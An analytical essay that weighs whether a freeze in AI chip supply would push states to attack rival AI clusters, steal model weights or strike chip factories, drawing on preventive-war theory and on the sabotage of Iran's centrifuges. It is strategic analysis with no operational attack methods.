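An open-weight model, such as Kimi K2.6, is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable machines can run it. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the same coding and agent tasks as the closed models that had earned Anthropic most of its revenue.

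The lag is larger for some skills. In cyber tasks, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test that asks models to interpret photographs of half-built furniture. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in its earlier tests. Public tests may understate the lag if developers of open-weight models train with those tests in mind.

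A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability, because progress is uneven. AISI reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill it had ever measured. The best open-weight model in June, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released between November 2025 and February 2026, before those jumps. CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

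Freely downloadable models limit how far behind a state can fall. A government with no AI developers of its own, or one whose developers have lost their clusters, can download a model that is a few months old. This makes machines relatively more important, because when both sides can run similar models, the side with more chips can do more with them. The limit would disappear if developers stopped publishing weights, and a government facing a freeze might order them to stop. Several of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so China could withhold their new models from the United States. But American companies have also published strong models, and everyone could keep the ones already downloaded.

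### Stealing the model instead

If A's main advantage is a better model, B could try to steal the weights instead of wrecking the machines. A simple formula compares the two. Let each side's output be the number of its chips multiplied by the useful work its best model does per chip. Then

A's lead = (A's chips ÷ B's chips) × (work per chip with A's model ÷ work per chip with B's model)

The table starts with A holding twice as many chips as B. Destroying 40% of A's chips cuts the first ratio by 40%. Stealing A's weights reduces the second ratio to 1 if B can run the model as efficiently as A does.

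| Work per chip, A's model compared with B's | A's lead today | After B destroys 40% of A's chips | After B steals the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 1.5 times | 3 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 3 times | 6 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

Stealing A's model gains B more than destroying A's chips whenever A's model does more than about 1.67 times as much work per chip as B's. For tasks that B's model can't do at all, that ratio is effectively infinite, and it stays so even if B destroys some of A's chips. Theft would let B do those tasks at once.

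Theft may also go unnoticed, and it doesn't require bombing anything. But a stolen model becomes less useful as A trains better models and open-weight models catch up. If the four-month lag of 2026 continued, an open-weight model would match the stolen one in about four months. In a freeze, A and the open-weight developers would probably both progress more slowly, so the stolen model would stay useful for longer. B also needs chips to run what it steals. With a few racks, B could get a lot of help from a stolen model on a few important questions, but it couldn't serve a whole economy. And theft does nothing to slow A down, which is a serious drawback if B fears A's next model.

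Developers take the threat of model theft seriously. Anthropic's prospectus lists foreign states and its own employees among the possible sources of theft, CBS News reports. The company also delayed starting to train a new frontier model by more than a month while it strengthened its defenses against weight theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. The possibility of theft alone thus caused a delay about half as long as the two-month delay from losing 40 units in the previous section's training example.

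### What an attacker could take away

Destroying a state's machines hurts it least when it needs its model for only a few decisive tasks, such as finding a flaw in an enemy's software or designing one weapon. A could do such work on 100 racks, so B would have to find and destroy more than 99% of A's 10,000 racks to prevent it. A also loses less if its model is much better than B's, because its surviving machines can still do things that B's can't. In both cases, B would do better to steal the weights or wait for a comparable model to be released for free.

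Machines matter much more when the two sides have similar models and use them on a large scale, such as to run millions of agents across an economy, defend many networks at once, or automate research. In these cases, A loses output in proportion to the chips destroyed, and backups of the weights don't help. The open-weight lag of a few months suggests that the two sides' models may often be similar enough for this to apply, at least outside areas where the newest models have just improved sharply.

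An attack on clusters therefore mainly slows a rival down. It can delay the next model, reduce the number of experiments and AI workers the rival can run, and force a choice between research and serving customers. It can't erase A's knowledge of how to build its existing models, or remove a capability that a small surviving cluster is enough to use. B would gain most by attacking before A finishes an important model, because afterwards A could copy the model file to another site within minutes.

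## Would a freeze give a state more reason to attack, or less?

A state would have most reason to slow a rival down if it otherwise expected to fall behind. Political scientists call a war preventive when a state starts it because it expects to be weaker relative to its rival later. The theory of preventive war gives some support to the idea that a freeze makes clusters targets, but it also suggests that a freeze that binds everyone could remove a reason to fight.

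### Why states fight although fighting is costly

War destroys things that both sides value, so two states that could foresee the result would do better to agree on it in advance without fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) treats the failure to reach such agreements as the central puzzle about war. The same puzzle arises with compute. In the example from the earlier sections, A has 100 units and B has 50. B could cut A's lead to 1.2 to 1 by destroying 40 of A's units. If A instead handed 18 units to B, A would have 82 and B would have 68, which is about the same ratio. Each side would have more machines than after an attack, and B would avoid the burden of attacking.

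Fearon finds two main reasons why states miss such bargains. First, each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. Second, no authority can make states keep their promises, which he calls a commitment problem. If A handed over 18 units, B would be stronger and could demand more. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland. The Finns refused, largely because they didn't trust him to stop there, and the Winter War followed.

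Chips may be easier to bargain over than islands, because they come in small lots that A could hand over gradually. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that rivals can settle through a series of small concessions when each one shifts the balance of power only slightly. War requires a large jump in power, such as from losing a mountain pass that decides who can defend a border. But a single lot of chips could cause such a jump if it gave B enough compute to train a decisive model.

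Preventive war comes from a commitment problem. If A is growing stronger, it can't credibly promise B that it won't use its future strength to extract more, because both know A will have every reason to break that promise. B may then attack while its chances are still good. Fearon stresses that B fights because it fears the terms it would have to accept in peace, even if it doesn't expect A to attack it later. German leaders risked a general war in 1914 partly because they expected Russia's army to keep growing, though Fearon doubts that this fear produced the war on its own.

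Powell gives a condition for when a state that cares enough about the future will fight:

Δ(1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the expected rise in A's chance of winning a war, and d is the fraction of the stakes that war would destroy. If war would destroy 10% of the stakes, B prefers to fight only if it expects A's chance of winning to rise by more than 11 percentage points. If war would destroy 30%, the rise must exceed 43 points. If it would destroy half or more, no rise is large enough. Large, rapid shifts are therefore dangerous, while states can usually bargain their way through small or slow ones.

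### What an attacker would have to gain

For an attack on clusters during a freeze, the comparison of benefits and costs is:

g · V · T > C

Here g is the gain in B's compute share, V is the yearly value to B of a 100% share, T is the length of the freeze in years, and C is the expected cost of the attack, including retaliation. In the example, B's share rises from 33% to 45%, so g is about 0.12. Suppose V is $1 trillion, a figure chosen only for illustration. The attack would be worth about $120 billion for each year of the freeze, or $600 billion over five years. If both stocks were instead tripling every year, B's gain would shrink quickly and be worth only about $90 billion in total. An attack that B expected to cost $300 billion would be worthwhile in a five-year freeze but not under normal growth.

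The formula assumes that every point of compute share is worth the same, which may be badly wrong. A few points could matter a great deal near parity and hardly at all when one side is far ahead. The formula also assumes that the attack succeeds, so a state unsure of success should multiply g by its estimate of the probability.

A freeze gives B a reason to attack early, because A can start to rebuild once chip supply returns. Each year of the freeze that passes reduces the value of an attack by about $120 billion. B may also expect to fall behind again when supply returns, if A can outbid it for the new chips. In that case, the freeze would be a period when B has stopped losing ground and can still do lasting damage.

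B would also have fewer peaceful ways to compete. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, sketch a model in which each of two rivals can either expand its own AI resources, such as accelerators, electricity and skilled workers, or degrade the other's. They describe the model as preliminary and do not quantify the choice. In a global freeze, neither side could buy more chips, so both might shift money and effort toward reducing the other's stock.

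Lasting damage also makes striking first more valuable. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each shoot the other in the back if they could do so safely. In his model, no peaceful settlement is stable once the gain from attacking first rather than second exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. He doubts that this alone explains many wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders put great weight on moving first, they didn't reason that one side would always attack whatever the diplomats agreed. The gunslinger comparison also fits clusters poorly, because B could not disarm A by destroying its chips while A still had its missiles.

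### Why a global freeze could make attack less likely

The formula measures how much B could gain by attacking, but preventive-war theory is mainly about how much B expects to lose by waiting. Suppose that before the freeze A's stock was tripling every year and B's was only doubling. B's share would fall from 33% to 25% after one year and 18% after two. A global freeze would hold it at 33%, so after two years B would be 15 points better off than without the freeze, and it wouldn't have had to attack anyone. That is more than the 12 points it could gain by destroying 40 of A's units.

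In Powell's terms, a complete global freeze sets Δ to zero for hardware. His condition is then not met whenever fighting causes any loss. A would also have less to fear, because B could not catch up by buying chips.

B could still gain share by attacking, but whether that would tempt it depends on how much states act on opportunity rather than fear. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgment that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war rather than a war of conquest. If Taylor was right, it matters more that a freeze halts a rival's growth than that it makes the rival's losses permanent. Other scholars see prevention as one cause among several, and few wars have had a single cause.

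Even under a freeze, however, both sides could keep improving their models and software, and a side that found a much better method could pull ahead with the chips it had. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, argues that there is a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If B believed that A was close, B would expect a very large shift in power whether or not anyone could buy chips. B might then want to attack A's clusters to delay its next model.

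States would rarely be sure how power was about to shift, and that uncertainty would weaken the case for a risky attack. *Peaceful Uncertainty* finds that standard models of preventive war predict too much fighting because they assume that states can foresee such shifts. In its own model, states estimate the future from past and present capabilities, and commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer. In a freeze, B would have to guess how long the shortage would last, how quickly A's models would improve and how much either would matter in a conflict.

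### When only one side can get chips

A one-sided freeze creates the fear of decline that a global freeze removes. Suppose B's supply stops while A's stock keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, the world's rate in mid-2026. B's compute share would fall from 33% to 16% in one year and 7% in two. If B's chance of winning a war fell by the same 26 points over those two years, Powell's condition would hold whenever fighting destroyed less than about a fifth of the stakes. The true drop would probably be smaller, because winning a war depends on much besides AI. Still, a one-sided freeze gives B a stronger reason to act early than any other form of freeze.

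But destroying clusters would do B little good, because A could replace them. The table shows B's compute share in several scenarios, assuming A keeps buying chips as planned unless B cuts off its supply completely.

| B's action in a one-sided freeze | B's share at once | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 16% | 7% |
| Destroys 40 of A's 100 units | 45% | 19% | 7% |
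| Cuts off A's chip supply | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Does both | 45% | 45% | 45% |

After two years, destroying the clusters has gained B less than half a point, while cutting off the supply has gained it 26 points. In a one-sided freeze, A's chip factories are therefore much better targets than its clusters. But as the last row shows, destroying the factories turns a one-sided freeze into a global one, where damage to clusters lasts. A state that had already attacked the factories would then have more reason to attack the clusters too.

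If Taiwan's factories were lost, China could gain ground on the United States, because its chipmakers might suffer less. By the earlier estimates, the American lead in installed compute is about 5 to 1. If the American stock then grew by 6% a year while Huawei added between a tenth and a quarter of China's present stock each year, the lead would shrink to between 3 to 1 and 4.6 to 1 after five years. The United States would then be in relative decline, but over years rather than months, and in Powell's theory a slow decline is a much weaker cause of war.

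### Would chip factories be the better target?

In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, technology analyst Ben Thompson writes that American AI depends on factories in Taiwan that Chinese missiles could easily destroy, even without an invasion. He argues that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to put TSMC out of operation.

The timing is a weakness in his claim. If the United States already had such AI, destroying TSMC would stop further growth but leave the existing lead in place, because the model weights and installed chips would survive. China would have a stronger motive earlier, when it expected the United States to reach a decisive lead but could still prevent it. This is the usual logic of preventive war, and it means the danger depends on what Chinese leaders expect of AI rather than on what it can already do.

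Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) make a similar argument in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*. Analysts have long thought that Taiwan's chips protect it, because a war would deprive China of them as well, but American export controls weaken this protection by cutting China off in advance. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that TSMC's expansion in Arizona makes the opportunity temporary, although they think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. China might therefore prefer to act while American dependence is still high.

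They also give several reasons for restraint. Taiwan matters to Chinese leaders mainly as a political question, and AI would be only an added motive. China's economy is fragile, and corruption scandals and a lack of combat experience raise doubts about its army's readiness. Chinese leaders may also think that American companies exaggerate how close they are to human-level AI, and China has instead put much of its effort into using AI in areas such as robotics. Even if a leader ignored all this, an open attack on Taiwan could mean war with the United States, so C in the formula would be far higher than for covert damage to a few data centers.

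Thompson's remedy is to keep China dependent on TSMC. He would sell China Nvidia chips and let Huawei order from TSMC's factories, while banning sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese plants. Fearon's theory offers some support for this. A rising state can reduce its rival's motive for a preventive attack by transferring part of its new strength to that rival, and European powers sometimes did this with territory. In the example, A adds 160 units in a year. To keep its lead at 2 to 1, A would have to let B have about 53 of them, or a third.

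B must also believe the promise. Chips that A has delivered stay with B, so sales would reassure B more than cloud access would. But B might still worry that A would stop selling once it was far enough ahead.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes the opposite view. At Davos, he called plans to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China a big mistake and compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He has the better case if the main danger is what China would do with more compute, but Thompson has the better case if it is what China might do when it expects to fall permanently behind. Both dangers are real, and selling chips to reduce the second increases the first.

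### What states did about rivals' nuclear programs

Nuclear programs offer the best evidence of whether states act on preventive motives, because several governments have considered bombing a rival's facilities before it could build a weapon. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars already under way. The Allies attacked a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in 1991.

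Outside such wars, Fuhrmann describes two surprise attacks, both by Israel, on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. The United States also hit Iraqi sites in 1993, and again in 1998 with Britain, during disputes that followed the Gulf War. Against these, he names seven pairs of countries in which one seriously considered attacking the other's program and held back:

- Egypt against Israel
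- India against Pakistan, and Pakistan against India
- the Soviet Union against South Africa
- the United States against China
- the United States and South Korea, each against North Korea

Israel and the United States had not attacked Iran when Fuhrmann wrote, but they bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Even so, states that considered a peacetime strike more often decided against it than carried it out. The true share that decided against it is probably higher, because some abandoned plans must have stayed secret.

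These states held back for different reasons. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute, partly because Indian officials feared international condemnation. The Soviet Union asked for American help against South Africa and didn't get it. American officials thought the likely consequences of attacking China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994 were too severe. A diplomatic agreement ended the North Korean crisis for a time, which is consistent with bargaining theory.

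But in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) analyzed cases from 1941 to 2000 statistically and found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor international condemnation reliably deterred states from attacking nuclear programs or considering an attack. States were willing to accept serious consequences when they saw a rival's program as a serious threat, especially if the two had fought before. Fox and colleagues re-ran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of past conflict, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test the finding on new cases.

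The statistics and the case histories seem to conflict, because Fuhrmann's own chapter describes governments that gave up plans to attack because of the likely consequences. This is possibly because the statistical study groups states that considered an attack with states that carried one out. The likely consequences might do little to stop a government from planning an attack but much more to stop it from carrying one out. The small number of cases also makes their effect hard to measure precisely.

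Two of Fuhrmann's other findings bear on AI. Attacks worked best when the whole program depended on a single facility, as in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. A country with many large clusters has no such facility, but a rival that relies on a few leading-edge chip factories comes much closer to having one. The second finding concerns rivals that already have nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, and some American officials wanted to strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but neither country attacked. Iraq did fire missiles at Israel's main nuclear site in 1991, during a war, but missed. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so there is little precedent for either openly bombing the other's clusters.

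Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. When a rival can see the investment, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace holds. But a state that can hide the investment may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. A rival that knows this may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is building anything.

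A very large data center is hard to hide, but a state can hide smuggled chips and the work a cluster is doing. Estimates of China's compute already differ by a factor of more than two. A global freeze would reduce one source of suspicion, because there would be no newly made chips to buy secretly. In a one-sided freeze, the state without supply would have a strong reason to smuggle chips, and its rival would have to guess how many were getting through.

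This record consists mostly of open attacks, which invite retaliation and condemnation. Covert damage, like the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, could have much milder consequences for the attacker, so a smaller gain or a shorter freeze could be enough to meet the condition for attack.

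## What did the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges achieve?

Iran's uranium enrichment program is the best-documented case of rivals destroying machines that a state couldn't easily buy again. Saboteurs damaged it several times between 2009 and 2021, and Israel and the United States bombed it in 2025 and again in 2026. Iran could still build some replacements throughout, so the case tests the argument about AI clusters for a shortage of chips rather than a complete freeze in supply.

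### Why centrifuges were scarce

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and bombs need about 90%. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium gas very fast in a tall cylinder, which pushes the heavier atoms toward the wall. One machine raises it only slightly, so engineers connect many of them into a cascade. Iran's cascades had 164 machines each until 2012, according to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) by Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems.

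Iran's first model, the IR-1, is based on an old European design that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole. It breaks often. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored the program, said that up to 10% of the machines could fail in a year, according to Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*

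Iran built IR-1s itself but needed foreign materials, such as tubes of a special high-strength steel. Sanctions and trade controls made these hard to get, so it relied partly on smuggling. USIP's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks*, published in early 2011, cites an estimate that Iran could build 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s in all. The estimate came from the Institute for Science and International Security, the Washington think tank where Albright and colleagues work. About 9,000 were in place and 2,000 had broken, so Iran could build between 1,000 and 4,000 more. Its position was therefore similar to a one-sided freeze on supply, weakened by smuggling.

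### What happened at Natanz

Stuxnet was malware, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, that interfered with the equipment controlling the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. It put extra strain on the machines and hid the cause from the operators. Security researchers discovered it in 2010.

Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009, the most it had had up to then. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 of them around the turn of the year. The IAEA's cameras recorded much of this. *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (Warrick, 2011) reports that Iran dismantled more than 10% of the machines over six months, and that hundreds of new ones then arrived. At the normal failure rate, as many as 430 machines might have broken in those six months, so the extra loss may have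 been closer to 600.

Many installed machines were not enriching uranium. The table's figures are the number of working cascades, which Albright and colleagues took from IAEA reports, multiplied by 164 machines per cascade. The last row also includes the increase of about 1,000 machines that the IAEA reported that month.

| Date | Machines enriching uranium |
|---|---|
| August 2009 | about 4,600 |
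| November 2009 | about 3,900 |
| January 2010 | about 3,800 |
| August 2010 | about 3,800 |
| November 2010 | about 4,800 |

Natanz took about fifteen months to get back to its August 2009 level. In mid-November 2010 Iran also briefly stopped all enrichment there without giving a reason. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) say in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* that Stuxnet may have caused the halt.

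Iran's production of low-enriched uranium rose from 80 to 120 kilograms a month during 2009 and 2010 despite the sabotage, according to IAEA figures cited by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Iran did this partly by feeding more raw uranium into the cascades for each kilogram of product. In autumn 2011 the plant was again getting about as much product from its raw material as it had in summer 2009, just before Stuxnet probably arrived, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2011).

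It isn't certain that Stuxnet broke the machines. Albright and colleagues also considered whether a badly made batch of centrifuges was the cause, though that wouldn't explain why the machines ran for months before failing. President Ahmadinejad admitted that foreign software had caused problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges. Langner points out that nobody outside Iran knows how many of the plant's controllers Stuxnet infected.

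### How long was the delay?

Early estimates put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at three to five years, and later ones at a matter of months, according to the Cato Institute. Albright and colleagues judged that Stuxnet had failed if its makers wanted to destroy the whole plant, but might have succeeded for a time if they wanted to break a limited number of machines and stay hidden. Albright's Institute for Science and International Security concluded in a February 2011 report, quoted by Iran Times, that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of enriched uranium.

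The same report suggested that the loss might still matter because Iran had so little material for new machines. By the Institute's figures, Iran could have added 2,000 to 5,000 centrifuges without the attack, so losing 1,000 cut that possible expansion by between a fifth and a half. But by late 2013 IAEA inspectors counted about 18,000 installed IR-1 centrifuges, so either the Institute's estimate was too low or Iran had found more materials.

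Langner argues that supply was not Iran's problem because it could make IR-1s faster than they broke. In summer 2010 it was running about 4,000 and had another 5,000 in reserve, so even the sudden loss of every working machine would have set it back no more than two years. He cites a 1981 earthquake that destroyed 4,000 Pakistani centrifuges but did not stop Pakistan from getting the bomb. He thinks Stuxnet's makers could have caused a catastrophe, and infers from the code that they chose instead to wear the machines out slowly and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. He estimates that Stuxnet itself also delayed Iran by two years, which is hard to reconcile with Iran's rising output.

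Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argues that the attack may have helped Iran on balance. According to Datamation, her reasons include that Stuxnet exposed weaknesses Iran would otherwise have missed, and that production rose the next year. But rising production doesn't show that the attack did no harm, because production might have risen faster without it.

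Her argument about timing is stronger. Firstpost quotes her as writing that a cyberattack could have given other countries valuable time if Iran had already been making weapons-grade uranium. In 2009 and 2010 Iran wasn't close to making any, and it had time to recover.

Lindsay (2013) argues in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* that Stuxnet at best slowed Iran's enrichment for a while. He also thinks it shows the limits of cyber weapons, because such a complicated operation is easier for strong states than for weak ones.

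Much of this disagreement is about what Iran would have done without Stuxnet. Natanz had three sections of 18 cascades each, 54 in all. In 2010 about 23 cascades were enriching, and they produced 120 kilograms a month. The next table gives estimates of the output lost over a year if more cascades would have been running without Stuxnet, each producing as much as those 23 did on average.

| Cascades running without Stuxnet | Uranium lost over a year | Equivalent in months of actual output |
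|---|---|---|
| 28, as in August 2009 | about 310 kg | 2.6 |
| 36, the first two sections | about 810 kg | 7 |
| 54, the whole plant | about 1,940 kg | 16 |

Only the last case comes near Langner's estimate of two years, and it is unlikely because the third section hadn't started enriching before the damage and some cascades were probably idle for ordinary reasons. A delay of three to seven months fits the evidence better. The delay made little difference in the end, as Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013, according to the Cato Institute.

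### Attacks on the workshops

In July 2020 an explosion and fire destroyed about three quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, according to Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. This damaged Iran's ability to make new centrifuges rather than its existing stock. The head of Iran's nuclear program announced that year that the country would build an underground assembly plant nearby. Satellite analysts thought in 2026 that work under a mountain near Natanz might be that plant, so the replacement may have taken more than six years. Iran could meanwhile build centrifuges elsewhere.

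In April 2021 an explosion cut power at Natanz. Zetter notes that official and press accounts of the damage conflicted. Iranian officials at first denied any harm to the plant but later admitted damage to centrifuges. Intelligence officials told the *New York Times* that recovery could take nine months or more.

Within a week of the sabotage, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, its highest level yet, which its president called an answer to the attack. By November it had 17.7 kilograms at that level, up from 10 in September, Radio Farda (2021) reports. The sabotage may have reduced the number of working centrifuges, but Iran moved closer to weapons-grade uranium.

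A small drone struck a workshop for centrifuge parts at Karaj, near Tehran, in June 2021. Iran blamed Israel, which didn't comment. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November that Iran was again making advanced centrifuges there. A senior diplomat said that the IAEA couldn't tell whether the workshop was running, because Iran wouldn't let inspectors in. Iran was also investigating whether the attackers had used the IAEA's cameras. The agency firmly denied that they had.

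### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites from June 13 to 24, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared that plant only the day before the bombing began. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

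Early American estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to two years. By autumn 2026, more than a year later, neither the IAEA nor the main satellite analysts had publicly identified a working enrichment plant. This interruption is much longer than any caused by an earlier attack, though a second war may account for some of it. That war began in February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

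The bombing may not have destroyed the centrifuges' most important product, enriched uranium. Before June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, potentially enough for several bombs if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran can now account for it. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that his agency believed a significant amount was in tunnels at Isfahan.

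Iran also made its program harder to monitor. Its president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA on July 2, 2025. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection rules in Cairo in September, but Iran ended that agreement in November, according to the IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published. Inspectors had previously visited Iranian sites almost daily, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports. By November 2026 they had returned only to the Bushehr power station.

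New construction has moved deeper underground. Israeli intelligence believes that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, in autumn 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026). *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez 2026), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds more building there in 2026 than ever before.

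NDTV's *"Surge In Construction" Seen At Iran's Suspected Nuke Site At Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) reports that CSIS could not confirm or refute the Israeli claim. CSIS analysts thought the site might become an assembly plant, an enrichment plant or a place for other weapons-related work. Gulf News' *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran’s deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) reports that the site didn't appear to be enriching uranium yet, and that even the largest American conventional bomb might not destroy it completely.

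In November 2026, the Institute identified another deeply buried site, halfway between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. Construction there became visible in December 2025, six months after the first bombing campaign. Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, reports that nobody outside Iran knows the site's purpose, though one analyst thought it might be a missile base.

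### Could a cluster's owner rebuild as Iran did?

Between August and November 2009 Iran installed roughly 500 centrifuges, an annual rate of about a quarter of its stock. That is close to the 23% a year in the severe chip shortage described earlier. The next table shows how long new supply would take to match a loss of 11.5%, the share of its installed machines that Iran replaced around the turn of 2010.

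| Supply | New machines per year, as a share of the stock | Time to match the loss |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in mid-2026 | 160% | about 4 weeks |
| Iran's centrifuges in 2009 | about 25% | about 5.5 months |
| AI chips if a tenth of the flow survives | 6% | nearly 2 years |
| AI chips in a total freeze | 0% | never |

Stuxnet's modest effect is therefore fair evidence of what sabotage would achieve during a severe shortage of AI chips, but weak evidence about a near-total freeze, where the same loss would last for years. A country with its own chip factories would be closer to Iran's position, while one that bought all its chips abroad would be worse off.

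Iran also had many spare centrifuges. Almost half of its installed machines weren't enriching uranium in August 2009, although some may not have worked well. AI clusters probably have far fewer spares, so an owner would have to replace losses with machines taken from less important work.

### Could the owner hide the machines, and could the attacker see the result?

Iran may have hidden thousands of centrifuges in tunnels, and a state could do the same with AI chips, which are much smaller. Running the chips in secret would be harder, because a centrifuge plant needs little electricity, while one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips draws about 120 kilowatts. A thousand racks would use as much power as roughly 100,000 American homes and would need cooling to match. Chips hidden in storage would add nothing to the state's computing capacity until it switched them on.

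An attacker would also want to know how much it had destroyed. During Stuxnet, the IAEA counted Iran's machines every few months and published the totals, but experts still disagreed about the damage three years later. No international inspectors count AI chips. Satellite images could show a burned building, and customers might notice slower service, but the attacker still wouldn't know how many chips survived or where their owner had moved them.

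That uncertainty affects the incentive to attack. If B couldn't tell whether it had destroyed 10 of A's 100 units or 40, it wouldn't know how much its share of compute had grown or whether it needed to attack again. It might also overestimate its success, just as early estimates of Stuxnet's effect were probably too high.

### Would an attack make the victim try harder?

Trita Parsi, who interviewed Iranian officials, says Iran expanded its program to show that pressure alone wouldn't work, according to the Cato Institute. Those officials had a reason to say so, since it made sabotage look pointless, and Iran was already expanding the program before Stuxnet. The step to 60% enrichment is better evidence that sabotage led Iran to expand, because it came within days of an attack and Iran publicly linked the two. But sanctions and the collapse of an earlier nuclear agreement were pushing Iran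 in the same direction.

That agreement, which Iran signed in 2015, reduced its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It removed roughly thirteen times as many machines from service as Iran replaced in late 2009 and early 2010. The reduction didn't last either. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the next year. Still, the agreement did more to limit Iran's centrifuges than any sabotage before 2025, which fits Fearon's point that a bargain can spare both sides the losses of a fight.

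An attack on AI clusters might change the victim's resolve less than the sabotage changed Iran's, because the United States and China are already investing heavily in AI. If chip supply were frozen, the victim couldn't respond by buying more chips, but it could attack the other side's clusters. Iran had no equivalent option, since neither Israel nor the United States depended on a scarce stock of centrifuges.

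### What the machines had already made

Like a trained model, Iran's enriched uranium can survive the loss of the machines that produced it. An attacker who wanted to stop Iran from building a bomb therefore had to find the uranium as well as the centrifuges. But Iran can't copy its uranium as a developer can copy a model's weights, and it can use the uranium only once.

The amount of enriched uranium Iran needed for a bomb didn't depend on how many centrifuges its rivals had, so its enemies could gain only delay from sabotage. In a contest over compute share, an attack would also increase the attacker's share, so an attack during a chip freeze might achieve more than the sabotage in Iran did.

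### Small secret attacks and large open ones

The need for secrecy limits how much damage a covert attack can do. In Lindsay and Kello's *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange of letters, Lindsay argues that Stuxnet had to stay secret to achieve anything, so its makers had to keep the damage small. He adds that the US government reportedly authorized $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear program, not counting the intelligence agencies' existing skills and equipment. Once researchers found Stuxnet, security experts around the world helped Iran remove it for free.

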